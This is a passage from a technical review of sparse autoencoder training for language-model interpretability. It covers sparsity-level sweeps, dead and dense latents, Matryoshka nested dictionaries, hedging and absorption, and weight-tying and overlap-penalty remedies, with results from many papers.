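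Zhang and colleagues tested the formula on artificial data with 30 combinations of family size and α². The point at which merging became the better option on half the inputs was always within 5.3% of the prediction. But this check compares the same two options on each input, so it mostly confirms the arithmetic. Training actual TopK SAEs is a harder test, and the prediction was off by at most one step of the sparsity budget in 12 of 16 cases. The other four all involved families of 16, where the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children.

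To test the theory on a real model, the researchers used public TopK SAEs for Pythia-160m and families of nouns from WordNet, a database of English words. They predicted in advance that members of a family would share the same strongest latent less often in families with a higher threshold. The correlation had to be −0.6 or lower to count as a success. It was +0.41, and a repeat on the larger Pythia-410m gave +0.49. Family size explained most of the positive correlation, but correcting for it left a correlation near zero, which doesn't support the theory either.

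They then used 50 families to design a new measure of how much better the decoder columns match a family's shared direction than the directions of its members. This gap should be larger where the threshold is lower. They fixed the procedure before applying it to new families, of which 75 remained after filtering at layer 6 and 41 at layer 11. With family size held constant, the correlation between the gap and the threshold was −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11. None of 500 sets of families with shuffled members gave a correlation as strong.

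Testing on new families guards against a measure that fits only the families used to design it, and the comparison with shuffled families shows that real word families matter. But the replacement test covers less of the formula. With family size held constant, the estimated threshold depends only on α², so the test shows that tightly clustered families have more parent-like decoder columns. It doesn't test the formula's dependence on *k*, or whether the penalty caused the pattern. The measure also differed between the layers, and at layer 11 the layer 6 measure did no better on real families than on shuffled ones.

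Zhang and colleagues rule out hedging because the encoder rows and decoder columns of the relevant latents have a median similarity of 0.94. This seems to be a mistake, because hedging affects the encoder and decoder alike and so would also produce a high similarity.

### Running a sweep

The formula is hard to use for setting λ, since nobody knows α or *k* for the concepts in a real model. A sweep is more reliable. Someone training SAEs could fix the width, train one from scratch at each L0 of 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800, and plot $c_{\text{dec}}$ against L0. The L0s on the steep part of the curve are too low. To choose among the rest, they can compare the precision and recall of single latents on labelled concepts, both common and rare. They should not base the choice on reconstruction error. The sweep has to be repeated for each new width or layer.

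| Sign | L0 too low | L0 too high |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between decoder columns | Rises steeply as L0 falls | Rises slowly or stays flat |
| Latents that suffer first | Those for common features | Those for rare features |
| Content of the faulty latents | Correlated features, in positive or negative amounts | Mixtures with no clear pattern |
| Best latent for a labelled concept | Few false alarms, many misses | Few misses, many false alarms |

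The last row comes from the spelling tests and from *SynthSAEBench*, where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same pattern. At low L0, only the few strongest latents fire, so a small unwanted component in a mixed latent seldom triggers it by itself. Mixed latents therefore give few false alarms, and high precision doesn't prove that a latent's direction is unmixed.

If the L0 turns out to be too low, retraining from a high L0 and lowering it is safer than raising the L0 of the existing SAE. Another option is to train at two L0s at once by adding their reconstruction errors. *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* reports that, in the 20-feature toy model, neither an L0 of 4 nor an L0 of 8 worked alone, but training at both recovered every feature, with the error at 8 weighted 20 times as heavily as the error at 4.

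A reviewer who receives a finished dictionary can't run a sweep, but she can ask for its L0 and for the results at nearby L0 values. She can also test the "deception" latent on honest transcripts about topics that often appear alongside deception in the training data, such as crime fiction, poker and fraud investigations. Frequent false alarms on these transcripts would suggest a merged latent, and adding more latents to the monitor would not remove those alarms.

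## Keeping latents alive during training

Some of a dictionary's latents may never fire, so its working size can be much smaller than its stated width. If two thirds of the latents are dead, the remaining third has to cover all the model's concepts, which can bring back the shortage of latents that causes hedging. Dead latents are more common at low L0, so lowering L0 may also shrink the working dictionary.

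### How a latent dies

A latent fires only if the nonlinearity doesn't set its pre-activation, the raw score from the encoder, to zero. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) distinguish two ways for a latent to die in a TopK SAE. Its score may be negative on every input, or it may sometimes be positive but never among the *k* largest. In a JumpReLU SAE, a latent can also die if its score always stays below its threshold.

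Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how the loss would change if the weight changed slightly. When a latent is stuck at zero, a slight change to its encoder row leaves it at zero, and its decoder column adds nothing to the reconstruction whatever its direction. Both gradients are therefore zero, so the latent can become active again only if something else changes, such as the SAE's bias or the scores of the latents selected instead of it.

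Some latents are dead before training begins. If *w* is a latent's encoder row and μ is the average activation vector, its initial score on an input *x* is

$$w\cdot x = w\cdot\mu + w\cdot(x-\mu)$$

The first term is the same for every input. Suppose one dimension of the activation is always about 1,000, while the others vary by about 1. A latent with a weight of +0.01 on that dimension gets +10 from it on every input, so it always fires. If the weight is −0.01, the latent gets −10 and never fires.

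Simon and colleagues measure the problem by the ratio γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ holds the standard deviation of each dimension. They derive the share of latents whose score is negative on all of 100,000 inputs as approximately

$$\Phi(-4.26/\gamma)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At γ = 1 this is about 0.001%. At γ = 15, roughly the value for the protein model AlphaFold3, it is 39%, and competition for the top 64 places among 8,192 latents raises the dead share to about 98%. Across 454 layers of language, vision, protein and genomic models, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the first kind of death at the start of training and 0.89 with the second.

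### Counting the dead

The number of latents counted as dead depends on how many tokens the researchers check, because no finite sample can show that a latent will never fire. Researchers commonly call a latent dead if it does not fire for 10 million tokens. If a latent fires at random on one token in a million, the chance that it does not fire in a million tokens is $e^{-1}$, or about 37%. Over 10 million tokens, the chance is $e^{-10}$, or about 0.005%. Real text requires a longer window than this calculation suggests, because a rare subject may fill one document and then not appear again for millions of tokens.

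*Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) reports the number of silent latents over two training windows, for dictionaries of 10,240 latents. At layer 4, 51 latents were silent for 100 steps (about 200,000 tokens), but only 9 were silent for 1,000 steps, so most of the 51 were firing rarely rather than dead. At layer 2, the count was 580 over the shorter window and only fell to 533 over the longer one.

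### Remedies

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic introduced resampling, which periodically reinitializes dead latents. The trainer identifies latents that have not activated during a chosen window, finds inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly, and redirects the dead latents towards what those reconstructions miss. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version that resets each dead latent's decoder column towards the largest reconstruction error in the current batch. Resampling stops if more than 80% of latents are dead.

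Ghost gradients, another method from Anthropic, work continuously. The trainer also computes a reconstruction from the dead latents and uses it to give them the gradient they would otherwise lack.

Another remedy is to initialize each latent's encoder row in the same direction as its decoder column, then let the two change separately during training. Each latent then starts out responding to the same direction it adds to the reconstruction. If the row and column started in unrelated directions, the latent would often add something irrelevant, and training would presumably stop it from activating.

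Gao and colleagues combined this start with an auxiliary loss, AuxK, which resembles ghost gradients. It has four steps:

1. Mark every latent that has not fired for 10 million tokens.
2. Compute the error left by the main reconstruction, $e = x - \hat{x}$.
3. Take the marked latents with the highest scores on this input, typically 512 of them, and add up what they would write to get $\hat{e}$.
4. Add the following term to the training loss, with α typically 1/32:

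$$\alpha\,\|e-\hat{e}\|_2^2$$

For example, if an SAE reconstructs everything about a passage except "poodle", the error points in the "poodle" direction. AuxK turns some dead latents towards that direction until one scores high enough to fire in the main reconstruction. This adds only about 10% more computation, because the SAE has already calculated the scores.

AuxK doesn't directly help a latent whose score is always negative, because the ReLU also zeroes its contribution to $\hat{e}$. Such a latent can recover only after the bias absorbs the average activation, which can be very slow. In artificial data with γ of 30 or more, Simon and colleagues found that 75% to 90% of latents were still dead after two million training steps. AuxK helped more at moderate γ, mainly by stopping the scores of further latents from falling below zero.

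Their own remedy is to set the bias to the centre of the activations before training, which removes the constant term from the scores. On a middle layer of the protein model ESM3, about 75% of latents ended up dead without any remedy and 25% with AuxK, but almost none with centring. Centring also improved the detection of known biological concepts. A centred dictionary of 2,048 latents had good detectors for 100 of 187 concepts, compared with 73 for an uncentred dictionary four times as large.

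Centring still leaves many latents dead when the activations vary mostly along a few directions. In the genomic model Evo1, four of 4,096 directions account for 99% of the variance, and 58% of latents were dead after training with centring. Rescaling the directions to equal variance prevented the deaths that this imbalance caused at the start of training.

A milder form of the same problem affects language models. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) found that the outputs of attention layers, which move information between tokens, effectively use only about 60% of their available dimensions. They initialized the latents within the directions that the data use most and switched to an optimizer called SparseAdam. Together, these changes cut the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1% in a dictionary of a million latents for Llama-3.1-8B.

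### Dead shares from 2024 to 2026

Many latents in the largest early dictionaries were dead. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three L1 SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and only about 12 million of the 34 million latents in the largest were alive. A newer paper, *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), covers dictionaries for embedding models used in medical search.

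| Source | Model | Width | Setting | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 million | L1 penalty | 2% |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 4 million | L1 penalty | 35% |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | L1 penalty | 65% |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 2 million | *k* = 32, no remedies | up to 90% |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 16 million | AuxK and matched start | 7% |
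| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, attention | 1 million | Start in active directions, SparseAdam | below 1% |
| *Explanations that Transfer* | Gemini embeddings | 9,216 | *k* = 64, no AuxK | 29% |
| *Explanations that Transfer* | Gemini embeddings | 9,216 | *k* = 256, no AuxK | 4% |
| *Explanations that Transfer* | Gemini embeddings | 9,216 | *k* = 64, AuxK | 0.4% |

The models, widths and sparsity levels differ between rows, so the rows are not a fair comparison of methods. The two Gemini rows at *k* = 64 are a cleaner comparison, but the AuxK result there is an average of 38 dead latents over three runs, with a margin of error of 116, so a single run could have noticeably more.

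Dead latents now look like a largely solvable problem for language models. Simon and colleagues could train TopK SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried. This remains harder for very sparse, wide dictionaries. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports that dead latents in such dictionaries took much longer to revive, even with an auxiliary loss, and that in some dictionaries not all of them revived.

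Someone training an SAE can therefore centre the bias, initialise the encoder to match the decoder, and add AuxK. If the SAE uses an L1 penalty, raising it gradually also helps. If many latents still die, the learning rate may be too high or the L0 too low.

### Rare latents and nested dictionaries

A latent for an uncommon concept can look dead. If a latent fires on average once in 20 million tokens, it has a 61% chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million tokens, the size that Templeton and colleagues used. Some of the 65% of latents counted as dead in their largest dictionary may therefore have been rare, although their data don't show how many.

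During training, the remedies for dead latents do not distinguish them from rare ones. Resampling overwrites a rare latent, and AuxK trains it on the current leftover error. Gao and colleagues note that their 10-million-token window sets a rough lower limit on how often a latent can fire. A longer window would protect rare latents but leave dead ones idle for longer.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that many apparently dead latents still fired, but far too rarely to count as alive within the window used. They interpret this as a sign that training had settled on a poor solution. The problem was worst at an L0 of 15 in Matryoshka SAEs, in which several nested groups of the first latents must also reconstruct the activation on their own. These SAEs had the best F1 overall but did less well at low L0, which they attribute to dead latents rather than to the nested design.

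Standard AuxK works poorly for nested dictionaries. It trains every dead latent on the error of the full dictionary, but a latent among the first 128 has to help reduce the much larger error left by those 128 alone. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave each nested size its own auxiliary loss, calculated from its own error. This reduced the number of dead latents and improved the dictionaries, especially at low L0. The result supports their explanation, but some latents stayed dead, so the experiment doesn't show how well a nested dictionary would perform at low L0 with no dead latents.

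### Latents that fire on almost everything

Some latents fire too often rather than too rarely. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls latents dense if they fire on more than 10% of tokens, and argues that they are meaningful. For Google DeepMind's Gemma 3 dictionaries, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) instead added a penalty on latents that fire too often, as described in *Gemma Scope 2*. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that the penalty prevented such latents from forming.

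The dense latents that Gao and colleagues examined in GPT-2 small give each side some support. The two densest, active on about 40% and 35% of tokens, track whether a token comes late or early in the text, which is useful for a language model to represent. Another fires on repetitive sequences, but a random sample of its activations mostly looked unrelated to repetition. Some dense latents were paired with another latent that had a nearly opposite output direction and no clear meaning. Gao and colleagues suspect that this second latent only cancels false activations, which would make it a fault of training.

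Density alone is therefore a poor reason to discard a latent. A large average activation can also produce latents that are always on, so it makes sense to subtract the mean from the data before interpreting a dense latent. Regardless of its meaning, a dense latent cannot detect a rare behaviour on its own.

### How common must a concept be?

Even a dictionary without dead latents has no latent for most rare concepts. In the bird photographs used in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), purple underparts were so rare that the SAE learned no latent for them, and none of the four images retrieved for the concept showed a bird with purple underparts.

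Templeton and colleagues estimated how common a concept has to be. They took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the training data, and checked whether the dictionary had a latent for it. In all three dictionaries, the chance of having one passed 50% at a frequency slightly below

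$$p_{50} \approx \frac{1}{\text{number of live latents}}$$

With 12 million live latents, a concept must appear about once in 12 million tokens to have an even chance of being in the dictionary. Suppose a concept appears once in every 100,000 documents, and each document is 1,000 tokens long. That is one mention in 100 million tokens, about eight times too rare. The dictionary would need roughly 100 million live latents to have an even chance of including it. If 65% of latents died, as before, training would have to start with nearly 290 million.

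For a dictionary of 65,000 latents, all alive, the same rule gives one mention in 65,000 tokens. This extrapolates beyond the study, whose smallest dictionary had a million latents. The rule also comes from concepts with one-word names in a single model, so it may not fit "deception", which has no fixed wording. Still, the rule suggests that a dictionary of ordinary size leaves out many concepts.

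The model may still have these concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but a search of the largest dictionary found latents for only about 60% of them. The search covered only the five strongest latents on each name, so it may have missed a few. The reconstruction can also convey a concept that has no latent of its own by combining other latents. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. A failed search for a latent therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the concept, and a probe trained on labelled examples is a better way to look for it.

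## Training with nested dictionaries

A wider dictionary has latents for more concepts and shows less hedging, but its general latents tend to have more gaps. A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, trains dictionaries of several sizes at once, each contained in the next. The smallest consists of the first few latents, and each larger one adds more. Every dictionary has to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents.

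*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on Gemma-2-2B. Noa Nabeshima had already proposed it independently on the forum LessWrong, and had also proposed the term "fragmentation" for what happens to general concepts as a dictionary grows. For example, a latent for female names first misses a few names, and is then replaced by a separate latent for each name. In this report's terms, fragmentation is splitting that loses the general concept.

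### The loss and a training step

Let the nested sizes be $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, where $m_n$ is the full width, and let $\hat{x}_m$ be the reconstruction from the first *m* latents alone. The loss adds up the errors at every size:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

A version with an L1 penalty also adds the penalty on the first *m* latents at each size. With BatchTopK, a training step runs as follows:

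1. Compute the scores of all the latents and keep the largest across the batch, as in an ordinary BatchTopK SAE.
2. Start from the decoder bias, add what the first $m_1$ latents write, and measure the error.
3. Add what the next group of latents writes to this running total and measure the error again. Repeat until the total includes the whole dictionary.
4. Add up the errors and adjust the weights to reduce the sum.

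The first latents affect every error in the sum, while the last group affects only one. The early latents therefore tend to represent concepts that reduce error on many inputs. After training, an analyst can use the full dictionary like any other SAE, or only its first *m* latents.

### Animal, dog and poodle

Suppose a dictionary has three latents in the order "animal", "dog", "poodle", and the nested sizes are 2 and 3. On a passage about a poodle, all three features are present, each with a strength of 1, and their directions are perpendicular. The table compares three dictionaries that all reconstruct the passage perfectly at full size.

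| Dictionary | Active latents | Error with 2 latents | Error with 3 latents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Poodle" absorbs "animal" and "dog" | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| "Dog" absorbs "animal" | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Ordinary SAE training favors the second dictionary because it needs only one active latent. Under nested training, it is the worst of the three. The smaller dictionary contains only its first two latents, and neither activates on the passage, so it reconstructs nothing and the error is 3. The "dog" latent's failure to activate now increases the loss because the smaller dictionary lacks the "poodle" latent that would compensate for it.

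Absorption can still lower the total loss if the sparsity penalty is strong enough. Under an L1 penalty with decoder columns of length one, the faithful dictionary's loss on this passage is 1 + 5λ and the second dictionary's is 3 + 1.73λ. The faithful dictionary has the lower loss only when λ is below about 0.61.

In the third dictionary, absorption between "animal" and "dog" still saves an active latent. Both latents are in the smaller dictionary, so the "dog" latent is always available to represent "animal" as well. Adding a nested dictionary of size 1 would add an error of 2 for the faithful dictionary and 3 for this one. Nested training therefore discourages absorption only when one of the sizes includes the parent but not the child.

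This matters for rare concepts. The last group holds 34,816 of the 65,536 latents in the main dictionaries that Bussmann and colleagues trained. Latents for deception and its subtypes could easily all end up in that group, where the nested loss adds nothing to stop them from absorbing one another.

A parent can also end up later in the dictionary than its child. If "dog" appears on 10% of inputs with a strength of 1, leaving it out adds 0.10 to the expected squared error. If "poodle" appears on only 2% but with a strength of 3, leaving it out adds 0.18. A single early latent would then mostly represent "poodle".

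### Tests on small models

Bussmann and colleagues first used artificial data with a tree of features in 20 dimensions, where each child feature could appear only with its parent. They trained an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, each with one latent per feature and an L1 penalty. At every training step, the Matryoshka SAE used ten nested dictionary sizes, the full width and nine others drawn at random.

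Parent latents in the Matryoshka SAE kept firing when their children fired, unlike those in the ordinary SAE, and the decoder columns matched the true directions except for small unwanted components. However, the researchers also adjusted the Matryoshka SAE's penalty to keep its L0 at the true value of about 1.23. They list this adjustment only for the Matryoshka SAE, so it may explain part of the difference.

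The next experiment used a four-layer language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one latent for female words, such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a separate latent for each name and a general female-word latent that activated on both. This example was hand-picked, but it shows that one dictionary can represent both a general concept and its special cases.

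### Results on Gemma-2-2B

For the main test, the researchers trained Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at five L0s from 20 to 320. The nested dictionary sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. They compared these SAEs with six other designs from SAEBench, trained on the same data in the same order. The table gives the results at an L0 of 40.

| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
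|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The probing results suggest that the low absorption rate does not come from latents that fire on almost everything. When each probe could use only the best latent, the Matryoshka SAEs beat the BatchTopK SAEs at every L0 on 35 yes-or-no tasks about professions, sentiment, languages, code and news. Many false alarms would probably have lowered those scores.

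Two further tests measured whether the researchers could remove one concept without disturbing others. In spurious correlation removal, they trained a classifier for professions on data in which profession and gender went together, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. They then silenced the latents for gender and checked whether the classifier became better at recognising professions. In targeted probe perturbation, they silenced the latents for one class and checked whether only that class's classifier got worse. The Matryoshka SAEs beat all six other designs on both tests. (*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) raises questions about such scores, which a later section takes up.)

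The Matryoshka SAEs also showed less sign of composition. Meta-SAEs, which break decoder columns into shared parts, explained 55% of the variance in the columns of the largest BatchTopK dictionary and 42% in those of the Matryoshka one. As width increased from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, the Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady on almost every measure, while other designs often got worse.

The slightly worse reconstruction is expected, since absorption and composition lower the error at a given L0. But when the researchers replaced the language model's activations with reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well with either design, at least at higher L0s.

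Matryoshka SAEs had no such advantage on small models trained only on chess or Othello games, where they did about as well as other designs at an L0 of up to 150 and slightly worse above that. The researchers suggest that an L0 above 150 is too high for a chess model with only 512 dimensions.

### The early latents hedge

In the table for the poodle passage, even the faithful dictionary has an error of 1 with two latents, because neither latent adds "poodle" to the reconstruction. The "dog" latent can reduce this error by adding a little "poodle". Chanin and colleagues therefore argue that nested training trades absorption for hedging, because its early groups are narrow dictionaries, where hedging occurs.

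The earlier example of hedging can show how large the effect is. Suppose again that 30% of inputs contain a dog of another breed ($p_{10}$) and 10% contain a poodle ($p_{11}$). The smaller dictionary has only a "dog" latent, the full one adds a "poodle" latent, and β is the weight of the smaller dictionary's error relative to the full one's. Without biases or a sparsity penalty, the angle θ by which the "dog" latent tilts towards "poodle" satisfies

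$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{\beta}{1+\beta}\cdot\frac{2\,p_{11}}{p_{10}}$$

With equal weights, as in the standard Matryoshka loss, the tilt is 9°, compared with 17° for a dictionary with one latent. At β = 0.25, it is 4°. The full dictionary limits the tilt because its "poodle" latent can correct for it on poodles but does not activate on other breeds, where the tilt still causes an error.

Absorption has the opposite effect on the "dog" latent's encoder, from which it subtracts some "poodle". Chanin and colleagues try to make the two effects cancel by giving each nested size its own weight:

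$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \beta_m\left(\|x-\hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \lambda S_m\right) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $S_m$ is the sparsity penalty on the first $m$ latents. This is the standard Matryoshka loss if every weight is 1, and the ordinary SAE loss if only the full dictionary has a weight above zero.

### Finding a balance

Chanin and colleagues tested this on artificial data with one parent feature and three children. The parent appeared on 25% of inputs, and each child on 15% of those. The SAE had four latents, and its smaller dictionary contained only the parent latent. At β = 0, the parent latent's encoder subtracted the children, as in absorption. When the smaller dictionary's error alone determined the parent latent, the encoder added them, as in hedging. At β = 0.25, the two effects nearly cancelled and the SAE was almost perfect.

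The researchers started each SAE from the correct solution, so the experiment shows how far the loss moves it from that solution, not whether training would find it from scratch. Giving the children equal frequencies also made the problem easier. When the children had probabilities of 2%, 20% and 50%, no single weight suited all three. At the best value, about 0.17, the parent latent still hedged slightly towards the most common child and had a small gap for the rarest. A separate weight for each latent might do better, but the researchers left that for later work.

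They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using nested sizes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 and an L0 of 40. The full dictionary had a weight of 1, and each smaller dictionary's weight was that of the next larger one multiplied by a fixed number. A multiplier of 0.75, for example, gives weights of 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1, from smallest to largest dictionary. The researchers trained ten SAEs for each multiplier, each with a different seed.

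A multiplier of about 0.75 gave better results than both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on targeted probe perturbation, splitting and sparse probing, and still scored well on absorption. Spurious correlation removal was better at higher multipliers. The researchers could not explain why the two concept-removal tests, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, gave different results, since they should measure the same thing.

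With ten seeds per setting, the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence comes from one layer of one model. The right multiplier depends on the number of dictionary sizes. With ten sizes, a multiplier of 0.75 would give the smallest dictionary a weight of only 0.08, so anyone who changes the number of sizes should choose the multiplier again.

Balancing the weights may not solve every problem with nesting. Zhang and colleagues argue informally that, if the smallest dictionary already has a latent for a family's shared direction, each member's own latent reduces the error by only α², so it doesn't fire when the penalty λ exceeds α². In the earlier "fruit" example, with three children and α² = 0.5, this lowers the threshold for merging from 0.75 to 0.5. At a penalty of 0.6, separate latents would give a lower loss in an ordinary SAE, but the nested one would use only the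 "fruit" latent.

*SAE++* (2026), which covers models that process images as well as text, argues that reusing the same early latents at every dictionary size causes a "semantic mismatch" between the levels. It proposes a cascade of SAEs instead.

### Number of sizes, weights and cost

Bussmann and colleagues also tested variations of the design on Gemma-2-2B, using shorter training runs of 200 million tokens. The table compares each variation with their standard design, which uses fixed sizes (usually five) and equal weights. "Prediction" means how well the language model predicts text from the reconstructions.

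| Change | Improves | Worsens |
|---|---|---|
| Three sizes | Prediction | Absorption, spurious correlation removal |
| Ten sizes | Absorption, slightly | Prediction, automated interpretability |
| New random sizes at each step | Nothing clear | Probing and spurious correlation removal, slightly |
| Larger sizes cannot adjust earlier latents | Absorption at low L0 | Prediction, probing, spurious correlation removal |
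| Weights in proportion to the latents each size adds | Prediction | Absorption, spurious correlation removal |

The fourth change corresponds to the hedging extreme in Chanin and colleagues' toy model, which may be why it reduced absorption but made the latents worse in other ways.

The last row seems to conflict with the finding that smaller dictionaries should have lower weights, but the two weighting schemes probably differed greatly. With the standard five sizes, weighting by the number of added latents would give the smallest dictionary about 6% of the largest one's weight, while a multiplier of 0.75 gives it 32%. Moderately reducing the smaller dictionaries' weights may therefore help, even if reducing them drastically brings back absorption.

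Training with five nested sizes took about 50% longer than training an ordinary SAE. The finished SAE takes no more compute to run, because nesting changes only the loss. At low L0, each size also needs its own auxiliary loss, as described in the previous section.

The early latents also use most of the sparsity budget. In a Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents and an L0 of 32, about 22 of the active latents on an average input came from the first 2,304. The remaining 94% of the dictionary, which holds most of the specific concepts, accounted for about ten. An L0 that seems high enough for the whole dictionary may therefore be too low for its later latents.

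Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, which cover models of up to 27 billion parameters, are also Matryoshka SAEs. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, the sizes of their nested dictionaries are probably random, drawn so that each doubling of size is equally likely. McDougall and colleagues still list as an open problem whether Matryoshka SAEs help with splitting.

### Distilling a reusable core

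Nested training doesn't guarantee that two runs will learn the same general latents. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, try to find a small core of latents that remain useful from one run to the next. They repeat a cycle of four steps:

1. Train a Matryoshka SAE in which the current core is part of every nested size.
2. Score each latent in the core and the smallest group by multiplying its activation by how much a small change along its decoder column would alter the language model's prediction loss. Take a high percentile of this product over many tokens.
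3. Keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score. This is the new core.
4. Copy the core's encoder directions into a new SAE, freeze them, and start everything else from random values.

The researchers ran seven cycles on Gemma-2-2B and found 197 latents that were in the core after both of the last two. They froze the encoder directions of these latents in new SAEs of 65,000 latents at several sparsity levels. As a check, they trained another SAE with a core of 197 random directions. This SAE almost stopped using its core during training, while the SAE with the distilled core kept using its own, so the procedure had found directions useful for reconstruction.

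The new SAEs improved on standard Matryoshka SAEs in several tests, particularly absorption and RAVEL. RAVEL tests whether changing one fact about something, such as a city's country, leaves other facts intact. Freezing may itself help prevent absorption, because a frozen encoder direction cannot learn to subtract a specific concept. But freezing would also preserve any gap the direction already had when the researchers copied it.

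Automated interpretability scores fell sharply at the lowest L0s. In the main comparison, the core latents did not count towards the sparsity limit, so the new SAEs could use more active latents than the standard ones. The researchers found similar trends when they repeated the test with the core included in the limit, so the extra latents are unlikely to explain the gains.

Finding the core took seven training runs, but each SAE that reuses it takes no more compute to train than a standard Matryoshka SAE. A core latent may behave differently in each new SAE, because each SAE learns its own threshold and decoder column for that latent. The method also tends to select latents that matter for predicting ordinary text, so a core of 197 latents is unlikely to include one for a rare behaviour such as deception.

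## Training with overlap penalties, consistency terms and explicit trees

Nested training reduces reconstruction accuracy somewhat and causes hedging in the early latents, so researchers have looked for other ways to prevent absorption. Most of these methods are based on how absorption changes the weights. The "dog" latent's encoder row no longer matches its decoder column, and the decoder columns for "dog" and "poodle" overlap.

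The reported gains can be misleading. Absorption usually falls when L0 rises, so a fair comparison holds L0 fixed. Some scores measure nearly the same quantity that the new objective penalises, so they would improve even if the latents matched the model's features no better. Pushing latents apart can also distort features that the model stores close together.

### Tied weights

The simplest remedy is to tie the weights, so that each latent's encoder row equals its decoder column. In the absorbing solution, the "dog" latent writes $v_1$ but reads $v_1 - v_2$. A tied latent that writes $v_1$ must also read $v_1$, so it fires on every dog, including poodles.

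Tying the encoder weights to the decoder weights removed absorption completely in the toy model with four features. When ten features shared nine dimensions, so that each overlapped with the others by about 0.1, the tied SAE again found the right directions, but its reconstruction error no longer fell to zero. If "violin" overlaps slightly with "dog", an untied encoder can subtract a little "violin" when it computes the "dog" activation. A tied encoder cannot, so its "dog" latent activates weakly on passages about violins.

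There is only indirect evidence of how much tying would harm SAEs trained on real models. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports an average cosine similarity of only 0.57 between a latent's encoder row and its decoder column in an SAE trained on text embeddings. The similarity was higher for latents that overlapped little with others, as expected if the encoder corrects for overlap, and tying would remove that correction. But absorption also makes the two vectors differ. In the fully absorbing dictionary for dogs and poodles, their similarity is 0.71 for both latents, so some of the mismatch in real SAEs may be a fault that tying would fix.

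The remedy also depends on how the SAE enforces sparsity. Suppose a tied TopK SAE with *k* = 1 has a "dog" latent along $v_1$ and a "poodle" latent along $v_1 + v_2$, both of length one. On a poodle, the "poodle" latent scores 1.41 and the "dog" latent scores 1, so only the "poodle" latent fires, and the reconstruction is perfect. On a terrier, the "dog" latent scores 1 and the "poodle" latent scores 0.71, so only the "dog" latent fires. The gap returns because only one latent can fire at a time, which keeps the "dog" latent off on poodles despite its positive score.

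Tying doesn't prevent hedging either, since the earlier hedging calculation already assumed that encoder and decoder share one vector.

### OrtSAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, leave the encoder free and penalise overlap between decoder columns. They add this term to the loss of a BatchTopK SAE with *m* latents:

$$\frac{\gamma}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(\max_{j\neq i}\,\cos(d_i,d_j)\Big)^2$$

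The penalty applies only to each latent's overlap with its nearest neighbour. Comparing all pairs among 65,536 latents would be slow, so the researchers shuffle the latents into eight groups at each step and search for neighbours within each group. A given parent and child are therefore in the same group at about one step in eight. Applying the penalty only on every fifth step, at five times the weight, worked about as well.

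The penalty targets absorption and composition, which both make a latent write part of another latent's direction. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) calculates that if the parent's strength is always *c* times the child's, the absorbing latent's column has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{1+c^2}$ with the true child direction. Its similarity with the parent's column is therefore $c/\sqrt{1+c^2}$. At equal strengths this is 0.71, so the squared overlap is 0.5, whereas the penalty is zero for the faithful dictionary.

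Korznikov and colleagues trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at eight L0s from 25 to 130. At an L0 of 70, absorption was 65% lower than in a BatchTopK SAE and composition 15% lower. They repeated the test at the same L0 on layer 20 of two models:

| Model and design | Variance explained | Overlap with nearest neighbour | Absorption | Spurious correlation removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.220 | 0.308 |
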